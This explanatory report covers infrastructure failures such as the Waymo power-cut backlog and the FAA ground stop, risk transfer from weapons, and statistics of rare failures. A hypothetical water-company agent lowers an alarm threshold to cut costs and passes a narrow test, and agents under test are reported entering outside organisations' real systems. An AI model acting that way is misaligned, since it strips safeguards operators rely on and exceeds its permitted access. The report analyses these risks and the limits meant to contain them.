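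A small change in demand can produce this kind of backlog. Suppose remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute (an invented figure). If 90 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to be answered. Each stopped car can also obstruct other cars, which may lead to more requests.

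Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. In February 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any one time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once, but a citywide power cut leaves many cars needing help together.

This explanation comes from Waymo, which would probably rather blame a staffing bottleneck than its driving software. It is plausible, because cars that were generally unable to cross dark junctions would not have made 7,000 successful crossings. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, said it was looking into the incident. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks that Mary Cummings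 considers essential to the safety of self-driving cars.

### A flood of messages in the air traffic network

The largest recent failure in American aviation involved the telecommunications network that brings radar data and radio signals to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controllers. Routers in the network choose paths for the data automatically, and controllers cannot work safely without them.

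At about 3:30 pm on 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States. Its network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The attempts disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic. Technicians traced them to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised after they blocked both sites, and flights resumed at 8:15 pm.

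FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the likely cause to Congress on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had tried and failed to install a new device at El Dorado on 21 October. He returned on 13 November without knowing that the site's main fibre-optic line had a fault, which prevented the device from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". This flooded a backup copper line with signals, which then spread through the network (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*).

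The companies disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an "incompatibility" between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new device, told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that the device worked exactly as configured. Cisco, which made the older routers, says in a report that L3Harris put devices with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network when they were better suited to its centre. The report is described in *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also blames the configuration, and poor monitoring by L3Harris.

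These explanations overlap more than the companies' statements suggest. If two devices work together in one configuration and flood the network in another, an engineer could call the problem an incompatibility or a bad configuration, and the difference matters mostly for deciding who should pay. L3Harris has asked for a change to the router software to prevent a repeat. If that change works, the older routers' inability to handle the flood was part of the problem, even though the installation triggered the flood.

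Bedford's account of a faulty line in Arkansas does not explain the excess traffic from Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), workers had installed a router in Texas a few weeks earlier, and it had also malfunctioned. A configuration shared by both sites would explain both problems better than a single bad cable. The FAA seems to have taken this possibility seriously, since it switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

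Backup lines did not solve the problem, because the flood at times affected both primary and backup connections. L3Harris was also slow to detect the problem, and Cisco's report says this prolonged the disruption. An FAA employee helped identify the Arkansas site hours after the trouble began. In November 2009, another router upgrade on the same network had disrupted air traffic, and the FAA found that a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed. Warning equipment had also failed in Ohio six years earlier.

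About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures, and all of them landed safely. More than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million people faced disruption over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. Most of this disruption resulted from stopping departures, which was probably the right decision because controllers had only intermittent radar and radio.

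The FAA's findings are still preliminary. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). He also accused the company of withholding its logs, which it denies. None of the competing explanations involves machine learning.

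### When protective actions add up to harm

Much of the equipment in these cases made matters worse while protecting something. The relay on the Sammis–Star line was meant to protect the grid from short circuits. Data centres in Virginia protected their computers, and Spanish generators protected themselves from high voltage. In San Francisco, cars waited for help because an unsafe manoeuvre could have hurt someone. Each action made sense for the device or vehicle that took it, at least when its settings were right, but together such actions disrupted whole networks.

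A network can fail when many devices react to the same condition in the same way. One data centre switching to its own generators hardly affects the grid, but if dozens switch within seconds, the grid suddenly loses a city's worth of demand. The owners may never have spoken to each other, and a test of any single building would have found nothing wrong.

Whether disconnections then spread depends on how each one affects the devices still connected. In Spain, losing a generator raised the voltage, which brought other generators closer to disconnecting. In Ohio, losing a line put more current through neighbouring lines. The Virginia data centres disconnected because the voltage was too low, and disconnecting them raised it, so the remaining data centres were not pushed to disconnect too.

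Suppose each disconnection in a power grid causes *k* further disconnections on average. If *k* is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − *k*) disconnections, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, only the size of the network limits the total. Each equal step towards 1 adds more disconnections than the last, so a grid can seem to tolerate shrinking safety margins for years and then fail completely. Real grids are more complicated, because *k* changes from minute to minute and large plants matter more than small ones.

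Making protection less sensitive would prevent some disconnections but put equipment at greater risk. A generator that stays connected through dangerous conditions may burn out, and large transformers can take a year or more to replace. After the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, most customers had power again within a day or two, partly because the equipment had disconnected before it could be destroyed. A better approach is to set limits for the network as a whole, so that devices stay connected during brief disturbances and do not all disconnect at the same threshold.

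Not all of these failures came from many safety devices reacting together. The alarm software in Ohio was not protecting anything when it froze, and the flood of messages in the FAA's network was not a safety response. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, one faulty sensor on each flight was enough to make the software push the aircraft's nose down.

### How much control does AI have today?

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI "is becoming essential to managing our energy grid" and warn that if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry". The warning is reasonable, but "managing" can mean anything from predicting tomorrow's demand to opening a valve, and these uses carry very different risks.

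The power sector uses AI mostly for forecasting and advice. Grid operators use machine learning to predict demand and the output of wind and solar plants. Other tools look for failing equipment or help staff read outage reports. Most protective relays still use fixed settings. The software that sets how much power plants produce generally relies on conventional optimisation, in which engineers specify the costs and limits and the computer finds the cheapest solution.

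Forecasting and control can overlap. Some grid operators feed wind and solar forecasts straight into the software that sends instructions to power plants every few minutes. If the forecast comes from a trained neural network, its errors can change what a power plant does without anyone reading the forecast first. Operators keep reserve generation to cover such errors, but an unusual mistake by the network in unusual weather could use up more of the reserve than they expect.

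Water utilities use AI in similar ways, to predict demand, find leaks and suggest when to run pumps. South Korea's state water company, K-water, has gone further and let AI adjust treatment at its Hwaseong plant, including chemical dosing. Mistakes are easier to catch at a treatment plant than on a power grid, because water moves slowly and staff may have many minutes to notice a wrong dose.

Humans still do most air traffic control. The FAA has begun to introduce SMART, which *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) describes as an AI-enhanced tool. The FAA calls it a data aggregator that does not feed the air traffic control system. Both the FAA and the tool's maker deny that it had anything to do with the November ground stop.

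AI has the most direct control in road transport. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, and the Chinese company Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. On these trips, software that includes trained neural networks steers and brakes with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxis are still a small share of traffic in most cities where they operate.

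No comparable figure seems to exist for power or water, where nobody publishes a count of the pumps, breakers or valves that trained software controls directly. A survey asking utilities whether they "use AI" would count a chatbot in the billing office the same as a controller in a treatment plant. Other published figures describe what AI might achieve rather than how much of the grid it runs. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), for example, estimates that sensors and AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines.

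No machine-learning controller has been publicly confirmed to have caused a large outage in a power, water or air traffic network. The San Francisco robotaxis come closest, but they worsened a disruption that a substation fire had started, and the limiting factor was how much human help was available. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few of them seem to directly control anything large outside road transport.

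## Do failures in weapons predict failures in critical infrastructure?

Few trained controllers run anything large, so most evidence of how they might fail has to come from elsewhere. Weapons are an obvious source, because software already picks targets in some of them and investigators have studied older automated ones closely. But a drone hitting an apartment building is a reason to distrust a water pump only if the same cause could make both fail.

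### Causes they could share

Distribution shift can affect any trained network, whether it steers a drone or sets a chemical dose. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI copes with variation that designers can represent statistically, while a crisis in infrastructure tends to bring events that nobody modelled. For example, a network trained to dose chlorine using five years of data on ordinary river water could get the dose wrong after ash from a wildfire washes into the river.

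The size of the problem in weapons doesn't predict its size in critical infrastructure, though. We can't use a drone detector's lower scores at night to estimate how well a dosing network would perform with ash, because the task, data and sensors all differ.

Poor supervision carries over from weapons to infrastructure more easily, and it can cause failures without AI. It is also the shared cause with the best evidence, because operators who could not see a problem contributed to both the missed Scud at Dhahran and the Ohio blackout. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI in infrastructure, adds that AI systems may act faster than people can check and approve their actions.

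Armies and utilities can also buy from the same suppliers, as the Nvidia computers in the Russian drones suggest. The three largest cloud companies received about 67 percent of global spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mukkamala's *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover*. Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, also cites an estimate that three AI companies account for about 88 percent of businesses' use of large language models through direct software connections.

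These figures mostly describe office software. A utility's chatbot may well run on one of those three companies' models, but a pump controller usually doesn't. Even a flawed part that both fields use may cause trouble in only one. A chip that overheats inside a small drone might run for years in an air-conditioned control room.

Finally, parts can interact in ways that nobody tested. The best-known theory of such accidents came out of a nuclear power plant.

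### Perrow's normal accidents

In March 1979 a small leak at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core kept giving off heat. A relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

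All this took 13 seconds, according to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes, and more than half the core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow counted four failures in the accident. In *Accidents, Normal*, a summary of his theory, he writes that three of them had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. He blamed two properties of the plant. It was complex, meaning that its parts affected one another in unexpected ways and its operators had to infer what was happening from indirect readings. It was also tightly coupled, so each failure led to the next with little time or slack in between.

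Either property alone is less dangerous. A university is complex, but it can find a substitute if a teacher is ill. A dam is tightly coupled and may collapse quickly, but engineers can understand why. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have accidents that nobody foresaw, however hard their staff try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though he expected them to be rare.

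Perrow lists weapons and air transport among complex, tightly coupled systems, and he includes power grids on the chart he used to compare systems. If he is right, a missile battery and a power grid can be prone to the same kind of accident even if they share no parts. Adding AI could make both more complex and more tightly coupled, because operators find a trained network's decisions hard to follow and automatic action removes delays in which someone might have noticed a mistake.

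Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. The Patriot missile system is an example. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the US Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. One battery's settings still allowed it to fire by itself once it left standby. When a false missile track appeared, an operator took the battery off standby, and it launched the missile that killed a US Navy pilot.

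The MIT engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, or adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting how they interact, and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Perrow partly agrees, writing that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so.

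The American ground stop of November 2026 gives each side some support. One shared network disrupted most of the high-altitude control centres, so the sectors were less separate than they looked on a map. But the system had a lot of slack, and every aircraft in the air landed safely.

Perrow's theory is less useful for deciding whether a particular utility should connect AI to its pumps next year, because it doesn't predict when an accident will happen or how likely one is. Perrow also defined normal accidents narrowly. He classed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl as avoidable mistakes, and by that standard the overgrown trees in Ohio and the slow clock at Dhahran were avoidable too.

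### How much damage before someone regains control

Paul Scharre, then at the Washington think tank CNAS, asked how much damage an autonomous weapon that starts attacking the wrong targets could do before a person regains control. He argued that this depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the weapon acts, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice and stop it. An army also has to count every other weapon of the same type in use, because copies of the same software probably have the same flaw.

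Scharre doesn't give a formula, but a rough one for total damage would be *D* = *n* × *r* × *t*, where *n* is the number of systems that fail, *r* is the damage each does per minute, and *t* is the number of minutes until someone stops them. A weapon's ammunition limits the damage it can do.

He illustrates this with two weapons that home in on enemy radars. A crew fires the HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target, though each weapon can hit only one target. A reusable drone with the same fault and several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles, unless a person had to approve each shot.

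Human approval did not prevent the Tornado shootdown, but Scharre argues that people could stop the Patriots afterwards, which kept a few deaths from becoming many. He also argues that thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same moment. This is only partly convincing, because crews with the same training who see the same wrong label could easily make the same mistake. Having many people involved helps most when some of them have other information.

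The same calculation works for infrastructure, but the values vary widely. Treated water may take hours to reach customers, which gives staff at a treatment plant some time to catch a wrong dose, but Spain's grid collapsed in 24 seconds. Unlike a weapon that runs out of ammunition, a faulty controller can keep sending bad commands for as long as it has power and something to control.

### Ten sites with one flaw

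Scharre describes how the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters shut down as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. His source is a retired general's remarks on television, so the details may be imprecise, but the incident is a good example of a common-cause failure.

Suppose ten pumping stations each have a controller that fails with probability 0.01 a year. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is negligible in practice.

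Now suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures come from a flaw that all ten share, and that this flaw always affects all of them together. The probability of losing all ten is then about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or once in a thousand years. Each controller is as reliable as before, but the chance of losing every station has risen by a factor of 10^17. Even if only one failure in a hundred came from the shared flaw, the chance would be about 0.0001.

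Suppose a city instead bought from two suppliers, each equipping five stations, and the two products had nothing in common. Losing all ten stations would require both products' flaws to appear in the same year, which has a probability of about one in a million. But either flaw alone could knock out five stations, so the chance of losing at least five together doubles to about 0.002. Using two suppliers therefore makes the city safer if it can manage on five stations, but increases its risk if it needs more.

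The one-tenth figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one for AI controllers. The example also assumes that the flaw affects every site at once, which requires a common trigger as well as a common flaw. The F-22s crossed the date line together, and the same voltage dips reached the data centres in Virginia. The Patriot's clock error, by contrast, grew with the hours since each battery's last restart, so two batteries with the same software could have failed on different days. Weather is a plausible common trigger for trained controllers, since a heatwave can cover a whole region.

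A failure is most informative about copies of the system that failed, so the Zaporizhzhia crash is better evidence about other drones with the same software than about a water company's systems.

There is also little evidence that one flawed AI model could disrupt many infrastructure operators. Thapa and colleagues included 226 sources in their review, of which 157 dealt with new means of attack and defence and only 23 dealt with failures spreading between systems. They call the evidence on such spread sparse.

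### Why infrastructure may be safer

Weapons have to work against an enemy who tries to make them fail by jamming drones, putting out decoys and camouflaging vehicles. People don't disguise infrastructure such as pumps to hide it from its own control system.

Armies also tolerate more error than utilities do. A cheap drone that misses half the time may still be worth buying because the operator can send another, but no utility would keep a safety relay that unreliable. War changes what counts as an acceptable risk. Dulac and colleagues note that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, while in wartime crew safety competes with the mission. Failure rates from weapons would therefore probably overstate those in a well-run utility.

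Infrastructure operators also face more outside checks. The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen say these duties include, where relevant, built-in limits that the AI cannot override. They want operators to match human oversight to the task. Software could balance a grid by itself within milliseconds, because no person could keep up, but it would need a person's approval before restoring service after an outage. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits.

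Engineers can also add simpler safety equipment to a system run by an AI controller. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure whatever the software does. If a fairly bad controller sends one dangerous command a year, and an independent protective device fails to block one such command in 100, the plant would have an accident about once a century on average.

If a plant's control software becomes unreliable, staff may be able to switch it off and run the plant by hand. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* recommends keeping manual overrides and independent monitoring for this reason. Many machines also have a safe state, a condition in which they do no harm, and they can often reach it by stopping. A lift with a fault can stay where it is until an engineer arrives.

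Infrastructure also usually has someone with authority over the whole network. Scharre compares war with the stock market, where trading programs helped push the main American share index down nearly 10 percent within minutes in May 2010. Regulators responded by introducing automatic halts for shares that fall too fast. Nobody can impose such a halt in a war, but a grid operator can often impose limits on everyone connected to the grid.

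### Where these protections fail

Shutting down critical infrastructure isn't always safe. If a water network loses pressure, dirty groundwater can leak into the pipes. A power cut can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home. Stopping air traffic control is safe only for aircraft on the ground, because those in the air still need to land.

A machine that shuts down automatically may still depend on other equipment afterwards. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, its three active reactors shut down correctly but still needed cooling. Waves more than 40 feet high then came over 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators that were supposed to protect against a loss of power.

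An attack weapon often has a better safe state than a power grid. In April 1999 an American crew over Serbia was steering a bomb by camera towards a suspected radar when they saw what looked like a church steeple. With about three seconds left, they steered the bomb into an empty field. A missile-defence battery is more like a grid, because doing nothing can kill people, as it did at Dhahran.

The relief valve calculation also assumes that the protection is independent. Suppose one dangerous command in ten comes from a faulty sensor, and the protective device relies on the same sensor. The device will miss all of those commands, and the plant can expect an accident about every nine years instead of every hundred. A separate sensor for the protective device costs more, but it matters more here than a better AI model would.

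Operators can lose the ability to run equipment by hand without anyone deciding to give it up. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) asks operators whether they could still do so if their AI became unavailable. Dragos sells security for industrial equipment, so it has a product to promote, but the question is a good one. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace some human labour and leave fewer chances for people to step in. The remaining workers would also get less practice, a problem with automation that Bainbridge raised long ago.

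Infrastructure, like weapons, can come under deliberate attack. In December 2015, attackers took over computers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Two months later, Scharre's paper said that everyone involved in running a nuclear plant wants it to run safely and that no enemy is trying to sabotage it, which was already too optimistic for power grids. An attacker who feeds false readings to a pump controller is doing much the same thing as an army that sets out decoys to fool a weapon.

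Utilities sometimes adopt technology quickly. They used to plan, buy, test and introduce new equipment in predictable stages, but HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* argues that competition and the promise of efficiency are disrupting this pattern. Pendleton and colleagues point to the 1990s, when utilities, though already regulated, began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle with.

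| Cause of failure in weapons | Does it transfer? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors lack time or useful information | Yes | How fast the process moves and what the screens show |
| Trained software meets unfamiliar conditions | Yes, where trained software controls equipment | How well other devices limit its mistakes |
| Copies share a flaw | Partly | Whether both fields use the same flawed component |
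| Parts interact in untested ways | Partly | The general risk transfers, but specific faults usually don't |
| An enemy deceives the system | Partly | Whether attackers can reach its sensors or network |
| Armies accept frequent misses | Mostly not | Whether utilities start to rush as well |
| Commanders choose an unlawful target | No | |

The causes of failure that carry over best from weapons to infrastructure have as much to do with how people install and supervise software as with the software itself. A utility could therefore learn more from the inquiries into Patriot missile failures, which involved no machine learning, than from an unexplained crash of an AI-guided drone.

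### Does better AI make the warning obsolete?

Better AI should make some of these failures rarer. Newer detectors lose less accuracy at night, and a dosing network trained on ash-filled rivers will handle the next one better. If inadequate software were the only problem, these failures would no longer be a warning once the software improved.

However, a better detector would not have kept trees off the power lines in Ohio or given the Patriot crew more than a minute to decide. An improvement can also bring new risk if everyone buys the same product. Suppose ten pumping stations install a new controller that fails with probability 0.002 a year instead of 0.01, but 50% of its failures come from a shared flaw, up from 10%. Each station fails one-fifth as often, but the yearly chance of losing all ten together is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, the same as before (0.1 × 0.01).

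A capable system can also do something that nobody authorised. This is a particular concern with AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps towards a goal and use other software. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* says an agent "doesn't fail the way a server fails", because it can finish a task by a method that nobody would have approved.

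Suppose a water company tells an agent to cut pumping costs while keeping the pressure within limits. A weak agent might misjudge demand and let the pressure fall. A more capable one might notice that a low-pressure alarm keeps starting an expensive backup pump, and lower the alarm's threshold. Costs would fall and the pressure might stay within limits for months, but the company would have lost a safeguard without knowing it. A test that measured only costs and pressure would catch the weak agent but might give the capable one a top score.

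Goal misgeneralisation is researchers' term for when a system pursues the intended goal in training but a different one in use. Thapa and colleagues list it among the ways people could lose control of AI in infrastructure. The water company's agent has a simpler problem, because it is pursuing the goal the company set, and the company forgot to forbid changes to the alarm.

More capable agents can find more ways to reach a goal, including ways their owners would forbid, but they may also be better at recognising what their owners want. Greater capability alone could therefore make unauthorised actions more or less common, but it increases the effects those actions could have.

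In 2026, AI agents under test entered outside organisations' real systems. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, wrote in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that infrastructure operators should treat these incidents as near misses. By his account, the intrusions were probably side effects of the agents pursuing some other goal rather than malicious attacks.

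Siemens Energy supplies infrastructure operators, so it may benefit if they spend more on security. For a utility, the incidents are better described as precursors than as "near misses", since Simonovich does not describe any agent that came close to operating a pump or a breaker. They contain two steps of a possible accident, in which an agent leaves its assigned environment and then acts on real systems, but not the remaining step, a harmful command to physical equipment.

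The agents under test had to break into real systems, but an agent that a utility installs to run its pumps would already have valid passwords and permission to send commands. This is a worry for operators who plan to give agents control. It doesn't apply to a simple trained controller that can only output a chlorine dose, because such a controller may get the dose badly wrong but can't log in to another company's network.

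Operators therefore need limits that the agent cannot change. The water company could let its agent read the alarm settings but not alter them, and use a separate device to reject commands outside a safe range. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment, which also includes isolation from other systems, a way to undo changes and human approval for some actions. Approval will do little good if the person has only seconds to decide and must rely on the agent's own description of its actions.

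Simonovich says that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. He gives no source for either figure. If the figures are roughly right, a utility could take a very long time to regain control, which is the delay Scharre worried about in weapons. Thapa and colleagues suggest that operators measure the whole period from the first unsafe action until someone contains it. An alarm that sounds within a second is of limited use if staff then need an hour to work out which agent to disconnect.

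## How much can be inferred from a handful of failures?

A clean record is reassuring only to the extent that there were many chances for a failure. This applies both to the absence of a confirmed large outage caused by machine learning and to a weapon that has never attacked the wrong target.

### What a clean record is worth

A drone that flies 300 missions without attacking the wrong object may be very reliable, or it may have been lucky. If a drone goes wrong on a fraction *p* of missions, the chance of *n* clean missions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean missions is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and at higher failure rates it is even smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

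The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 5 percent when *p* times *n* is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works for more than about 30 trials, and the table gives exact figures for fewer.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
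|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An army could be satisfied with a drone after 300 missions without an error, then use it 10,000 times and have it attack the wrong object 100 times. Smaller tests rule out even less. In the Ukrainian defence ministry's September test, each company had at most three attempts. A drone that hit the vehicle on all three could still have a miss rate of 63 percent.

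The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that the probability of failure stays constant, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, points out. The Patriot missile system's probability of failure rose the longer it ran. After 8 hours, its clock error was too small to make it lose a Scud, so the Army could have made 3,000 eight-hour runs without a failure. The rule of three would then have put the failure rate below 0.1 percent, even though a battery left on for 100 hours was almost certain to fail.

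Similar trials also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in San Francisco last December, but all during the same power cut, so those crossings are little evidence of how the cars would handle a power cut in snow.

Engineers can also overestimate risk when they combine several upper bounds. Suppose a control system has ten parts and will fail if any one of them does. Each part has passed 300 tests, which gives it an upper bound of 1 percent, and adding these bounds gives 10 percent for the whole system. But if the parts really had a combined failure rate of 10 percent, at least one would almost certainly have failed a test. The same tests support a bound of about 1 percent for the whole system. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against compounding pessimism in this way, and against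 comparing one option's upper bound with another's ordinary estimate. For example, a buyer might reject a new controller with no failures in 300 tests (an upper bound of 1 percent) for an old one with one failure in 200 (an estimate of 0.5 percent), although the new one has the better record.

Engineers usually know something about a new drone before its first trial, too. Suppose that earlier drones of a similar design attacked the wrong object on 5 percent of missions, and that engineers give this experience as much weight as 100 missions of the new drone. After 300 clean missions they would have, in effect, 5 failures in 400, or 1.25 percent, which is higher than the rule of three's upper bound of 1 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such knowledge openly, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". But the estimate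 then depends on how similar the old drones were to the new one, which people can dispute.

### What one failure adds

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a whole fleet of drones shares a dangerous flaw. One drone then fails in a way that is four times as likely if the flaw is shared as if it is not. The odds become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent. The failure has roughly tripled the probability of a shared flaw, but the drones still probably don't share one.

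Most people learn of a failure through a report, however, so the likelihood ratio has to compare how likely the report is with and without the flaw. Suppose the chance of such a failure in a given year is 40 percent if the fleet shares the flaw and 10 percent if it doesn't, which gives the ratio of four. Suppose also that journalists choose crashes for their drama and seldom learn the cause. If unrelated problems such as jamming cause a dramatic crash in one year out of three, the chance of at least one crash story is 60 percent with the flaw and 40 percent without it. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the same engineer should end up only about 14 percent confident that the fleet shares the flaw.

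Each further failure multiplies the odds again, provided it is separate evidence. Two failures with a ratio of four would raise the engineer's estimate to 64 percent. With a ratio of 1.5, it would take six failures to raise it above 50 percent. A second article about the same crash adds almost nothing unless it contains new evidence. Much of the international coverage of the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, repeated one New York Times investigation.

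Bayes' rule also explains why people can reasonably disagree after the same accident. If a failure has a likelihood ratio of four, someone who put the chance of a shared flaw at 1 percent should raise it to about 4 percent, while someone who started at 50 percent should raise it to 80. The accident can't settle their disagreement, because most of it comes from what they believed beforehand. They could make more progress by discussing why one of them thought a shared flaw was so unlikely, perhaps because the fleet uses software from several suppliers.

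A year without a failure is also evidence. On the figures above, such a year is 60 percent likely if the flaw exists and 90 percent likely if it doesn't, so it should lower the estimated probability of the flaw from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

All the likelihoods in that example are invented, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent decades trying to answer similar questions with measured numbers. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, to find out how close other events had come to damaging a reactor's core.

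American nuclear plants must by law report failures of safety equipment and departures from their licence conditions. A laboratory in Idaho screens the reports and discards about 85 percent of them. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that, for the rest, an analyst may use an existing risk assessment or adapt a computer model of the plant to match the event. Because the event has already happened, the analyst sets its probability to 1, but keeps the usual failure rates for safeguards that worked or weren't needed. The model then calculates the probability that enough of those safeguards would also have failed for the core to be damaged.

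Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. If both emergency generators fail together once in every 500 times they are needed, and the last pump that could cool the core without them fails once in ten, the event has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to core damage. Sometimes there is no such event, but staff discover that a generator has been out of order for three months. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over those months.

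Under the thresholds in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, as an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and as a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The first threshold can be higher at plants where an ordinary shutdown carries more risk. It was 18 in a million at the Waterford plant, so a transformer fire there in March 2024 that scored 6 in a million didn't count as a precursor.

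One of the highest scores of recent years came from a plant where the staff did almost everything right. On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds that may have reached 130 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down and both emergency generators supplied power. Storm debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water, but operators bypassed it and the generator kept running. Outside power returned after about 25 hours.

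NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) scored the event at 8 in 10,000. About 35 percent of that score came from one hypothetical sequence in which both generators failed, two separate systems for pumping water into the reactor failed, and operators could not restore power within 30 minutes. Inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance. A count of broken rules or injured people would not have included this event.

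The score would have been about ten times higher without the portable generators and pumps that the plant kept for emergencies, but there was little experience of how reliable this equipment was. A review had found that portable generators were 3 to 10 times as likely as permanent ones to fail to start, so the analyst tripled the failure rates in the model and recorded this as a major uncertainty.

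The NRC's list of significant precursors starts in 1969 and excludes Three Mile Island, where the core melted. Adding up the events' scores gives a rough check on the method, because the total is the number of core-damage accidents they should have produced on average.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their scores | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.0 | 1 (Three Mile Island) |
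| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 2010–2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

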